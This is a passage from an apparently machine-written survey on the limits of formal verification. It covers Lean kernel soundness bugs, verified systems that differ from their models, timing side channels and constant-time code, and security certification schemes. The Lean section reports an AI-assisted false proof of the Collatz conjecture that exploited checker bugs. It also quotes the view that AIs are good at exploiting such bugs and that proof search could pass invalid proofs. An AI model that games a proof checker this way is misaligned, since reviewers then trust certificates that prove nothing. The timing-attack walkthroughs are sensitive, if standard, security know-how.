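The size field in the ZIP header also exposed a flaw outside lean-zip. Lean's runtime, which is partly written in C++, reserves 24 bytes of bookkeeping plus the number of bytes that a program requests. If an archive gives the largest possible 64-bit number as its size, the sum wraps round:

$$24+(2^{64}-1)\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads as much of the file into them as it can. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the overflow, because Lean proofs assume that the runtime is correct. A size check in the unverified archive module would have stopped this archive before it reached the runtime.

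A fault in the proof checker is more serious, because it can make any statement look proved. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. This unsolved conjecture says that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows.

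skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' own account of the cause. Lean programmers define data types by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Because "tree" then occurs inside another type, "list", the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type and checks that. But some types have parameters that none of their fields mention. Such a parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the programmer had put there.

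Kumar's proof put a meaningless expression in that position, one that reads a field of one structure from a value of an unrelated structure. Lean's front end would normally reject this, but a metaprogram, which runs while Lean processes a file, can send definitions straight to the kernel. nanoda did check the position, but the version that accepted the proof didn't compare the structures' names, a different bug that its developer had fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

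The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, reports in its release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) that the bug also defeated comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the flaw to prove that 0 = 1, with no unusual axioms listed. He warns that the proofs behind any safety certificate based on Lean would need to be rechecked. He also quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, who expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

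De Moura had reason to expect them. Six days earlier, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three more, including one that got past comparator. Lean FRO's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a false proof that even this version accepted, though nanoda rejected it. The kernel sometimes treated two expressions as equal only because the short codes it used to compare them happened to match, so it could answer the same question differently at different stages.

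These bugs contradict some claims about AI-written proofs. Klaus and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof, and Kleppmann had called it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. An honest author is still unlikely to trigger such a bug, because the exploits need carefully malformed definitions. But an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept could find one without anyone intending it.

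Users can also choose to add to the trusted base. Lean's `native_decide` option lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-extraction function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. Given a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. The security firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who had Lean list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one for `native_decide`, whereas Brossard's proof showed no such sign.

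SMT solvers have similar faults. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced overflow check in the solver cvc5 could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs.

### Models that differ from the running system

Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layers of unverified code that connect the verified part to the network and the disk, five were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

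One of the bugs in Verdi affected recovery after a crash. If the server couldn't open its saved data, it started as if there were none. That is reasonable on a new machine, but opening a file can also fail because the program has too many others open. The server could then restart without data it was supposed to keep. The proof assumed that the connecting layer would restore the data correctly.

Csmith, the tool that generates random C programs, also found errors in CompCert before the clean result of early 2011. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr (2011) give this example:

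```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0 because it compared the two values as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295. This mistake and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to these conversions. Csmith found no wrong results from the verified optimisation passes, although it found errors in the corresponding parts of every other compiler tested.

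Another CompCert error involved the formal model of the processor. For PowerPC machines, the compiler could produce an instruction containing a number too large to fit in the 16 bits allotted to it. The proof didn't rule this out because the model set no limit on the number. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected the instruction, so the error didn't reach a finished program.

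Category Labs proved, for a model of its Monad blockchain, that every accepted transaction can pay its fees, but its C++ code didn't match the model. To save time, Monad executes transactions in parallel on provisional account balances, and repeats a transaction if a balance it relied on has changed. One group of programmers relaxed this rule so that code needing only a minimum balance could record just the minimum. Others were writing the fee check at the same time on a separate branch, and their code didn't record what it had assumed about the balance, so the check could use an outdated figure. A node on the test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay, and the company fixed the bug long before launch. Category Labs later proved the C++ function equivalent to the model, and believes that this proof would have exposed the error.

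### Two readings of the record

Apart from the disputed libcrux proof, these flaws were all outside what a valid proof covered. That is nearly true by definition, because if the checker is correct, a proved property can't fail in the model, so any flaw has to be somewhere else. A more useful way to judge verification is to compare verified software with similar software that nobody verified.

Csmith provides such a comparison because the same tool tested every compiler, but the lean-zip experiment doesn't. Its fuzzers found no memory errors in the application code, but Lean is a memory-safe language, so an unverified Lean program might have done as well. Claude, which didn't know that the code was verified, credited Lean's type system for the absence of memory errors. The theorems mostly concern whether the output is correct, which sanitizers don't check.

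The less favourable reading is that attackers can simply target whatever the proof doesn't cover. KRACK worked without breaking the secrecy of the key, and a crash in a server's archive parser takes the server offline even if its decompression works correctly. AI models also reduce the effort needed to search the unproved parts.

Both readings are compatible. A proof lets defenders concentrate on the remaining code, and Fonseca and colleagues found that most of the broken assumptions involved a small part of the trusted base, where verified and unverified code meet. How much this helps depends on what an attacker can do after compromising that code. On DARPA's helicopter, attackers who controlled the unverified camera software still couldn't reach the flight controls, but in lean-zip nothing separated the archive parser from the rest of the program.

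### Specifications written by AI

According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who heads the software testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further defects in the code. Wilson has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues also found defects in formally verified code.

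June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now lead the verification company Proofcraft, have a narrower concern, that developers may feel safer than they are if AI systems write the specifications. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that lets customers delete their own files, together with a specification and a proof. If the model takes "their own files" to include everything the customer's employer owns, it may put the same mistake into both the code and the specification. The proof will then be valid, and a reviewer who sees that it passed may check the permissions less closely.

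Companies that build verification tools accept part of this. Kleppmann predicts that the difficulty will move to defining the specification, which he writes still takes expertise. The journalist Cade Metz quotes Clark Barrett, co-chief executive of &Truth, as saying that the methods AI has used to settle open mathematical problems can also verify software. Metz adds that someone must first specify how the software should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything. Barrett's colleague Ilya Sergey compares verification with the calculations engineers make before building a bridge, which also start from a load someone has chosen.

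Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* argues that writing a specification exposes hidden assumptions, because the writer has to name everyone the system trusts and every property it must preserve. This is a good argument for writing specifications by hand, but it doesn't apply much if a model writes them and nobody reads them.

Dividing the work between people and AI is a better answer to Andronick and Klein. Lean FRO describes Hex, a family of algebra libraries for which people write the specifications and AI agents write the code and the proofs. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) gave an agent a seven-year-old program whose proof no longer passed the latest prover. The code already contained its specifications, so the agent's task was to repair the proof. In both cases, a mistake by the AI should make a proof fail. But as AI takes over the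 rest of the work, the human part becomes the slowest, and companies will be tempted to automate that too.

### Remedies and their limits

Lean FRO plans to make independent checking routine by February 2027, with commands that recheck a project using a chosen kernel or all the kernels supplied with Lean. It also publishes known exploits as tests for anyone writing a checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using more than one kernel helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is usually true of a single bug, but Kumar's proof exploited a different bug in each of two kernels.

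Checkers can also share a bug if one copies another. The checker lean4lean, written in Lean, had the July fault because its handling of data types was translated from the official kernel's. Carneiro (2026) proves parts of this checker correct in *Lean4Lean*, and that work has exposed one soundness bug. Adding more checkers cannot reveal that a valid theorem leaves out something users need.

A proof about the compiled program covers more of the trusted base. The compiled program includes the Lean runtime, so an attempt to prove that lean-zip's machine code never writes out of bounds would have failed at the faulty allocation. The seL4 proof and the Anthropic and Theorem proofs extend to machine code, but CompCert's PowerPC error shows that the processor model behind such a proof can be incomplete.

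Developers who can't prove the fast version of a program correct sometimes compare it with a slower verified one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that FlashProve, which proves which language model produced a reply, has a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The two agreed on every test, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare the formal statements by hand.

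Specifications and models can be tested like programs. When Lean FRO added a mathematical model of floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to approximate fractions, it compared the model with the native implementation on cases from a standard test suite. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. A tester can also check whether a specification accepts a useless program. Replacing lean-zip's compressor and decompressor with functions that return their input unchanged would show that the equation doesn't require compression.

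Formal specifications also make it easier to find faults before attempting a proof. Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty C++ balance check and the design document, and the model missed the bug in repeated trials. With the formal specification, it first produced an invalid proof sketch, but it found the bug when asked for a counterexample. The company has also seen agents spend days trying to prove false statements, then disprove them immediately when asked to.

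This kind of testing can't check a property that nobody has thought of. Category Labs realised only afterwards that it should also have proved that Monad never cancels a transaction unnecessarily. A tester who compared the 2005 Wi-Fi proof with real devices would have confirmed that the key stayed secret, but wouldn't have checked how many times a phone would install it unless someone had thought to ask.

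## Secrecy properties that no single run can show: information flow and constant-time code

A single run can break almost every rule discussed so far, from staying inside a buffer to returning the right answer. Secrecy is an exception, because a program can leak a secret even though each of its runs, taken alone, is correct.

### A password check that leaks the password

This function compares a guess with a stored password of eight characters:

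```c
int check(const char *guess, const char *secret)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
        if (guess[i] != secret[i]) return 0;   /* stop at first difference */
    return 1;
}
```

It accepts the right password, rejects all others and stays in bounds, so a proof of functional correctness would succeed. But a guess with a wrong first character takes one pass through the loop, and a guess with a right one takes at least two. Suppose each character is one of 64 symbols. An attacker who can time the replies tries all 64 symbols in the first position, keeps the one that takes longest, and moves on to the second. In the last position, the right symbol is the one the function accepts. This takes at most

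$$8\times 64=512 \text{ guesses.}$$

Without the timing, each rejection rules out only one password, and the attacker may need up to $64^8=2^{48}$ guesses, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$. At a thousand guesses a second, that would take nearly 9,000 years, compared with half a second for the timing attack. One pass takes about a nanosecond, so in practice the attacker has to repeat each guess to average out timing noise. Even with 10,000 repetitions of each guess, the attack takes less than an hour and a half.

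In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) note that timing attacks on passwords go back at least to the early operating system TENEX. They credit a 1996 paper by Paul Kocher with making cryptographers widely aware of the danger.

### Noninterference

Let $O(l,h)$ be everything the attacker observes when a program runs on the public input $l$ and the secret input $h$. Depending on the threat model, that may be only the output, or the running time as well. A deterministic program satisfies noninterference if

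$$\forall l\;\forall h_1\;\forall h_2\quad O(l,h_1)=O(l,h_2).$$

The attacker then learns nothing about the secret, because the attacker would have seen the same thing with any other secret. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982 for systems with several users. They required that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains how noninterference differs from an ordinary property. A trace is the sequence of states a program goes through in one run. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a program satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is an example. Noninterference is not an ordinary property because whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the program has. Clarkson and Schneider call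 a property of the whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Another hyperproperty is an average response time below one second over all runs, since one slow reply doesn't necessarily violate it.

A finite part of one run is enough to show that a program violates a safety property, while a violation of a $k$-safety hyperproperty can take finite parts of up to $k$ runs to show. Noninterference for deterministic programs is 2-safety, so the witness to a violation is a pair of runs. For `check`, the guess `aaaaaaaa` takes two passes if the stored password is `abbbbbbb` and one pass if it is `bbbbbbbb`. Anyone can check this witness by running the program twice, so leaks of this kind are semi-decidable, as memory errors are.

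Violations of other policies take more runs to show. Suppose a system splits a key into $k$ shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and must never output all $k$. If it outputs one share per run, it takes $k$ runs to show a violation.

### Checking two runs as one

Most verifiers reason about one run at a time. Self-composition lets them prove noninterference anyway. The verifier makes a copy $P'$ of the program $P$, renames all its variables, and treats the two as a single program. In the notation of preconditions and postconditions, with $o$ for what the attacker observes, it then has to prove

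$$\{\,l=l'\,\}\quad P;\,P'\quad \{\,o=o'\,\}.$$

The secrets $h$ and $h'$ may differ. To include timing, the programmer adds a loop iteration counter to $o$. The proof then fails for `check`, and the solver's counterexample contains two passwords that the attacker can tell apart. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same reduction works for every $k$-safety hyperproperty, using $k$ copies of the program.

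Two copies of a program can be much harder to verify than one. To compare the copies when $P'$ runs after $P$, the verifier needs an invariant that describes exactly what the loop in $P$ computed. Running the copies in lockstep often avoids this, because the invariant can then be as simple as "both copies are at the same position".

### When a program makes random choices

A program that draws random numbers, or whose threads run in an unpredictable order, can behave differently on two runs with the same secret. Noninterference as defined above would reject it even if it leaked nothing. Generalised noninterference allows this variation. For any two runs, it requires a possible third run that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, so whatever the attacker sees must be possible with any secret.

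This policy mixes "for all" with "there is", and *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) notes that it is not $k$-safety for any $k$. Suppose a program outputs both 0 and 1 when the secret bit is 0, but has output only 0 in a million runs with the secret bit 1. Those runs suggest a leak but don't prove one, because the next run might output 1 and be the run the policy requires. No finite set of runs can refute the policy. Clarkson and Schneider prove this for all possibilistic policies, which ask only which observations are possible, so testing can't even show that a program violates one.

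Possibilistic policies are also weak. A program that outputs the secret bit 99% of the time and the opposite bit 1% of the time satisfies generalised noninterference, because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is.

Nondeterminism also causes problems for proofs. A proof of functional correctness such as seL4's establishes refinement, meaning the code does only what its specification allows. Refinement preserves every ordinary property, since removing runs can't add a bad one, but it can destroy secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit refines this specification but reveals the secret.

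Hardware designers face the same problem. A processor's specification may let it respond to an interrupt, a signal from another device, after any instruction. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, point out that a processor could respond immediately only if a secret bit is 1 and still meet that specification. Refinement does, however, preserve 2-safety, because a subset of the runs contains no new pairs. A proof can therefore carry secrecy from a specification to code by requiring that public data alone determine everything the attacker sees.

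### Deciding what a program may reveal

Making `check` take the same time on every guess would still not give it noninterference, because whether it accepts a guess depends on the password. A password check has to reveal that much. Declassification is the deliberate release of information about a secret, and the policy has to specify what the program may release. If $D(l,h)$ stands for the permitted information, the requirement becomes

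$$\forall l\;\forall h_1\;\forall h_2\quad D(l,h_1)=D(l,h_2)\ \Rightarrow\ O(l,h_1)=O(l,h_2).$$

For a password check, $D$ is whether the guess is right. The guess `aaaaaaaa` is wrong for both passwords `abbbbbbb` and `bbbbbbbb`, so $D$ is the same for both. The running times differ, so `check` violates the policy. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) extends self-composition to such policies.

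Someone has to choose $D$, and they may choose one that permits too much. If $D$ is the whole password, every program satisfies the requirement. Even a $D$ that is sensible for one guess doesn't limit the number of guesses, so the policy needs a separate rule, such as locking the account after ten failures.

A policy can instead limit the amount of information a program may leak. If all passwords are equally likely and a deterministic program can produce $n$ different observations for a given guess, seeing one of them multiplies the attacker's chance of naming the password by $n$. Information theorists count this as $\log_2 n$ bits. A check that reveals only "right" or "wrong" leaks one bit. The original `check` has nine possible observations, one for acceptance and one for each position of the first wrong character, so it leaks about 3.2 bits. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and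 Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) proves that a limit of $q$ bits is a $k$-safety hyperproperty with $k=\lfloor 2^q\rfloor+1$. To show that `check` leaks more than one bit per guess, a tester therefore needs three runs that produce three different observations.

### Constant-time code

The exact running time of a program depends on the processor, so cryptographers reason about a leakage trace instead. It records, step by step:

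- which way each branch goes
- the address of each memory access
- the operands of any instruction whose duration depends on them

Code is constant-time if any two runs that differ only in their secrets have the same leakage trace. This is noninterference where the observer sees the leakage trace. Despite the name, constant-time code can take more time on a longer message, provided the length is public.

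The trace includes addresses because a processor keeps recently used memory in a fast cache. Reading from the cache takes a few cycles, and reading from main memory can take hundreds. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, describes a cache that stores memory in 32-byte blocks. If a program reads from a secret address, an attacker who finds out which block it used learns all but the lowest five bits of the address.

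A constant-time password check examines all eight characters every time:

```c
unsigned char diff = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
    diff |= guess[i] ^ secret[i];   /* stays 0 only if all match */
return diff == 0;
```

The only branch tests `i`, and the addresses depend only on `i`, so the leakage trace is the same for every password.

Static verifiers try to prove that code is constant-time for all inputs. According to Reineke, the tool ct-verif applies self-composition to the compiler's intermediate code, while Binsec/Rel explores programs with symbolic values in place of concrete inputs. A simpler analysis labels every value as public or secret and rejects a program that branches on a secret or uses one as an address. Lau and colleagues built one in about two days, with a machine-checked proof that it is sound. It accepted a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher in under a second.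 Such an analysis isn't complete, so it rejects some harmless programs.

Labels can also travel with the data while a program runs. TIMECOP does this with Valgrind, a tool that normally reports decisions based on memory the program never set. The tester marks the secret as unset memory, and Valgrind reports every branch or address that depends on it. One run can reveal a leak because the tool tracks where the secret flows and doesn't need to compare observations across runs. But it examines only the path the run takes.

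Statistical timing tests need no model of what leaks. The best-known tool, dudect, which Oscar Reparaz, Josep Balasch and Ingrid Verbauwhede published in 2016, measures the code many times on two classes of input, typically one fixed value and random values. It then computes

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average time in a class, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of measurements. A $t$ beyond about 4.5 in either direction is strong evidence of a leak. If the averages differ by 10 nanoseconds and the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000, reaching that value takes about 400,000 measurements per class. The test covers effects of the real compiler and processor that a static verifier may leave out. However, a low $t$ shows only that these two classes are hard to tell apart with this many measurements. A leak that affects one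 key in a billion would almost certainly go unnoticed, and certified security evaluations have missed leaks too.

### Compilers that put the branch back

The reference code for the encryption standard ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, has to turn each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1665. To avoid a branch, its programmers used a mask, as Mozilla's bug tracker records in an entry by jschanck, *Add defenses against compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber's poly_frommsg and similar functions*:

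```c
mask = -(int16_t)((msg[i] >> j) & 1);             /* all zeros or all ones */
r->coeffs[8*i + j] = mask & ((KYBER_Q + 1) / 2);  /* 0 or 1665             */
```

Purnal (June 2024) reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that versions 15 to 18 of the Clang compiler could turn this into an ordinary `if` on the secret bit. According to PQShield, his employer, Clang detects that the mask has only two possible values and selects the instructions predicted to be fastest. The branch only slightly changes the duration of the whole decryption step, which takes more than 100,000 processor cycles. Purnal's demonstration still recovered a secret key in under ten minutes by timing complete decryptions on his laptop.

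Clang had not violated the C standard, which doesn't regulate how long code takes to run. In its vulnerability record, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE places the fault in the source code, because the function "does not prevent Clang from emitting a vulnerable secret-dependent branch". Even a proof that a compiler preserves a program's results, such as CompCert's, would not by itself rule out the change. Böhme cites work by Vijay D'Silva and colleagues, who found that several provably correct optimisations can introduce leaks. For example, a compiler may remove a line that overwrites a password in memory after use, because the program never reads that memory again.

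The problem extends beyond one function. For *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of two compilers for six types of processor. They ran the binaries with different keys and compared the traces. Of 5,716 binaries, 7.5% contained a secret-dependent branch that the compiler had introduced, and 6.4% a secret-dependent memory access. Some of these leaks were in HACL*, whose source code has been formally proven free of them. These percentages don't measure the risk to a typical user, since the team didn't test whether attackers could exploit the leaks, and the most common processors were less affected. The team may also have missed some leaks, because it compared only eight traces per test.

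Kyber's developers moved the selection into a separate file, where Clang couldn't detect that the mask had only two values. In Purnal's thread, Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether this would fail if someone enabled optimisation across files. He suggested combining the secret with a variable that is always zero but that the compiler must treat as changeable. He considers assembly code more convincing, since no compiler optimises it, and recommends automated checks of the finished binary either way.

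### Instructions and processors that leak

A binary without secret-dependent branches or addresses can still leak secrets through how long its instructions take. Kyber's code also divided secret values by the constant 3329. Compilers usually replace such a division with a faster multiplication, but Bernstein and colleagues found that common settings, such as optimising for small code, produce a real division instruction, which on many processors takes longer for some numbers than for others. Using these timing differences, they recovered keys in all ten attempts on each of two devices, within four minutes on a small Arm microcontroller and within two to four hours on a Raspberry Pi 2. They then extended Valgrind to detect variable-time instructions, ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations, and found further potential leaks.

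Processors differ in which instructions take variable time. Lau and colleagues note that HACL* assumes multiplication takes constant time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors.

Spectre undermined the leakage trace itself. Consider this line, where `A` and `B` are public arrays and anything stored beyond the end of `A` is secret:

```c
if (i < size) y = B[A[i]];
```

In the program as written, `i` is always in range when the lookup happens, so no secret reaches the trace. But a processor that mispredicts the comparison may read `A[i]` beyond the end of the array and use the secret stored there as an address in `B`, which changes the cache. Newer definitions of constant-time code therefore include the steps that a processor executes after a misprediction.

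In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved that information flows between programs on seL4 only where the security policy permits it. The theorem covers only storage channels, such as data that one program leaves in memory for another. Böhme writes that Spectre violated the verified property five years later, which is slightly too strong, because Spectre's leaks reach the attacker through timing. Still, Spectre showed that programs on seL4 could leak secrets to each other despite the proof.

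Some processors leak data that a program never uses as an address. To save time, a data-dependent prefetcher finds values in memory that resemble addresses and loads the data at those addresses. In 2024 Boru Chen and colleagues published GoFetch, an attack on this feature in Apple's M1 processor. They chose inputs so that an intermediate value would resemble an address only if a guess about part of the key was right, then checked the cache to see whether the processor had loaded data from that address. The attack extracted keys from several constant-time programs, including an implementation of Kyber. Those programs followed the rules of constant-time code, which allow secrets to be stored in memory.

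### Contracts between software and hardware

Programmers can't avoid leaks that processor makers don't document. A hardware leakage contract addresses this by specifying, for each instruction, what the processor may reveal. Let $C(\sigma)$ be the trace of everything the contract allows to leak when execution starts from the state $\sigma$, and let $A(\sigma)$ be what an attacker observes on the actual processor. The programmer and the hardware designer each have something to prove:

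$$\text{Program:}\quad C(\sigma)=C(\sigma')\ \text{ if } \sigma \text{ and } \sigma' \text{ differ only in secrets}$$

$$\text{Processor:}\quad C(\sigma)=C(\sigma')\ \Rightarrow\ A(\sigma)=A(\sigma')$$

(The caches and other internal parts start in the same condition in both runs.) Together these give $A(\sigma)=A(\sigma')$, so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. The programmer doesn't need to know how the processor works, nor does its designer need to know which programs it will run.

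Reineke illustrates this with a processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor satisfies a contract that allows the divisor to leak, and also a stricter one that allows only the answer to "is the divisor 0 or 1?" to leak. It violates a contract that allows only the number being divided to leak.

Lau and colleagues have proved both halves for a small processor that runs part of the RISC-V instruction set and has branch prediction and interrupts. Their machine-checked theorem establishes that the cycle-by-cycle timing of the Salsa20 binary on this processor doesn't depend on the key or the message. The proof also exposed an omission in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register, so a program that writes a secret to that register reveals it. Earlier work on constant-time software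 for RISC-V had not accounted for this leak, and the contract had to account for it before the new proof could succeed. The theorem doesn't cover power consumption or programs with several threads, and it assumes a model of the memory system.

Commercial processors offer weaker guarantees. Arm and Intel provide modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever their data, and RISC-V has a similar guarantee that needs no mode switch. On Apple's M3, Arm's mode also turns off the prefetcher that GoFetch exploited, but on the M1 and M2 it doesn't. According to Reineke, none of these guarantees rules out timing differences that arise when the processor guesses a branch wrongly, and nobody has yet worked out how to express the guarantees precisely as contracts.

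Testers can still look for violations. The tool Revizor generates programs with pairs of inputs that a contract treats as indistinguishable, runs them on a real chip and looks for a difference. Any pair that produces one shows that the chip breaks the contract, and this method has uncovered several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the idea to open designs before manufacture. Proofs have so far succeeded only for fairly simple processors. The designs of commercial chips are secret, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for even their makers to verify with current methods.

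## What security certificates assert

Few buyers can get a proof about a router or smart card, so they rely on certificates, in which an outside party reports the result of examining a product or its maker. None of the certificates described here supports the claim that a product has no vulnerabilities.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for certifying the security of IT products. A private laboratory examines the product, a national agency reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the result. Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at such a laboratory, writes in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* that the process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

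The vendor first writes a Security Target, which defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, what those parts are supposed to protect, and what the vendor assumes about users and the environment. The laboratory examines only those claims, so a vendor can remove a function from the evaluation by assigning it to the environment. For example, if the Security Target leaves password checks to the customer's company directory, the laboratory assumes they work and does not test them.

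Protection Profiles limit this freedom. A Protection Profile is a standard set of requirements for one category of product, such as firewalls. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) notes that European profiles let customers choose how thorough the evaluation should be, while American ones fix it. The American scheme has since dropped the seven assurance levels and requires each product to match its profile exactly. Elsewhere the levels remain in use:

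| Level | Official name | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

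A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the vendor added requirements beyond those the level includes. Makers of smart-card chips usually add the strictest vulnerability analysis.

In that analysis, evaluators look for possible attacks and rate each by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. An attack that needs more than the level allows for doesn't count against the product, so a product can pass even if the evaluators know how to break it. At the basic level, evaluators only search public sources for known flaws and test whether any work on the product. Patel points out that no procedure can prescribe how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

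Even EAL7 requires formal verification only of the design, whereas the proof of the seL4 microkernel extends to its code.

### An operating system for friendly users

An assurance level measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product against its vendor's claims, and those claims can be modest. In the early 2000s Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the evaluation assumed a non-hostile and well-managed community of users (cited in Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). Most internet-connected computers don't meet that assumption.

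Let $T_c$ be the threat model in the certificate, and let $T$ be the one that the buyer actually faces. Even if the evaluators had proved that the product has no vulnerability relative to $T_c$, the result would carry over to the buyer only if

$$T\subseteq T_c.$$

Raising the level from EAL4 to EAL7 would make the examination more thorough, but it would not add a single hostile user to $T_c$.

Janovsky and colleagues also matched Common Criteria certificates with the US government's vulnerability database. They found 3,114 vulnerabilities affecting 362 certified products, and 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The correlation between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with average severity was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe flaws.

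Both figures depend on how hard people searched each product for flaws, and they exclude smart cards because that industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They are therefore weak evidence about the effects of certification, but they give some reason not to treat a high certification level as a promise of few flaws.

### Cryptographic modules, aircraft and organisations

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or software libraries that encrypt data and store keys. A laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms, produces correct results on test data, tests itself, and controls access to its keys. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones mostly add physical protection. For example, level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, and level 3 requires the module to respond when someone opens it.

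A certificate covers only what is inside the module's boundary. OpenSSL had a module validated under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, but Heartbleed was in the library's code for network connections, outside that boundary. The module's certificate therefore remained correct while servers that used the module leaked data from their memory.

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that aviation authorities accept for software on aircraft. Engineers assign software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from A (a catastrophe) to E (no effect). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. In the program that added 40 bytes for a title and 40 for an author, each decision has only one condition, so the two tests meet this criterion but still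 miss the overflow. The standard also requires tests derived from the software's requirements, and one of those might include a document with both a title and an author.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold for the actual system, and they must still run some tests on the aircraft's hardware. Airbus has used the analyser Astrée on flight control software. However, DO-178C concerns accidental failures, and separate standards deal with attackers.

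ISO 27001 and SOC 2 apply to organisations. An ISO 27001 auditor checks whether a company identifies its information security risks, decides how to treat them and follows those decisions. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, such as removing the access of departing staff. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months.

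In plain words, each regime supports one sentence:

| Regime | What a successful result means |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A laboratory examined this version, in this configuration, against the claims in its Security Target, and it passed. |
| FIPS 140-3 | This version of the module met the standard's requirements on the systems where the laboratory tested it. |
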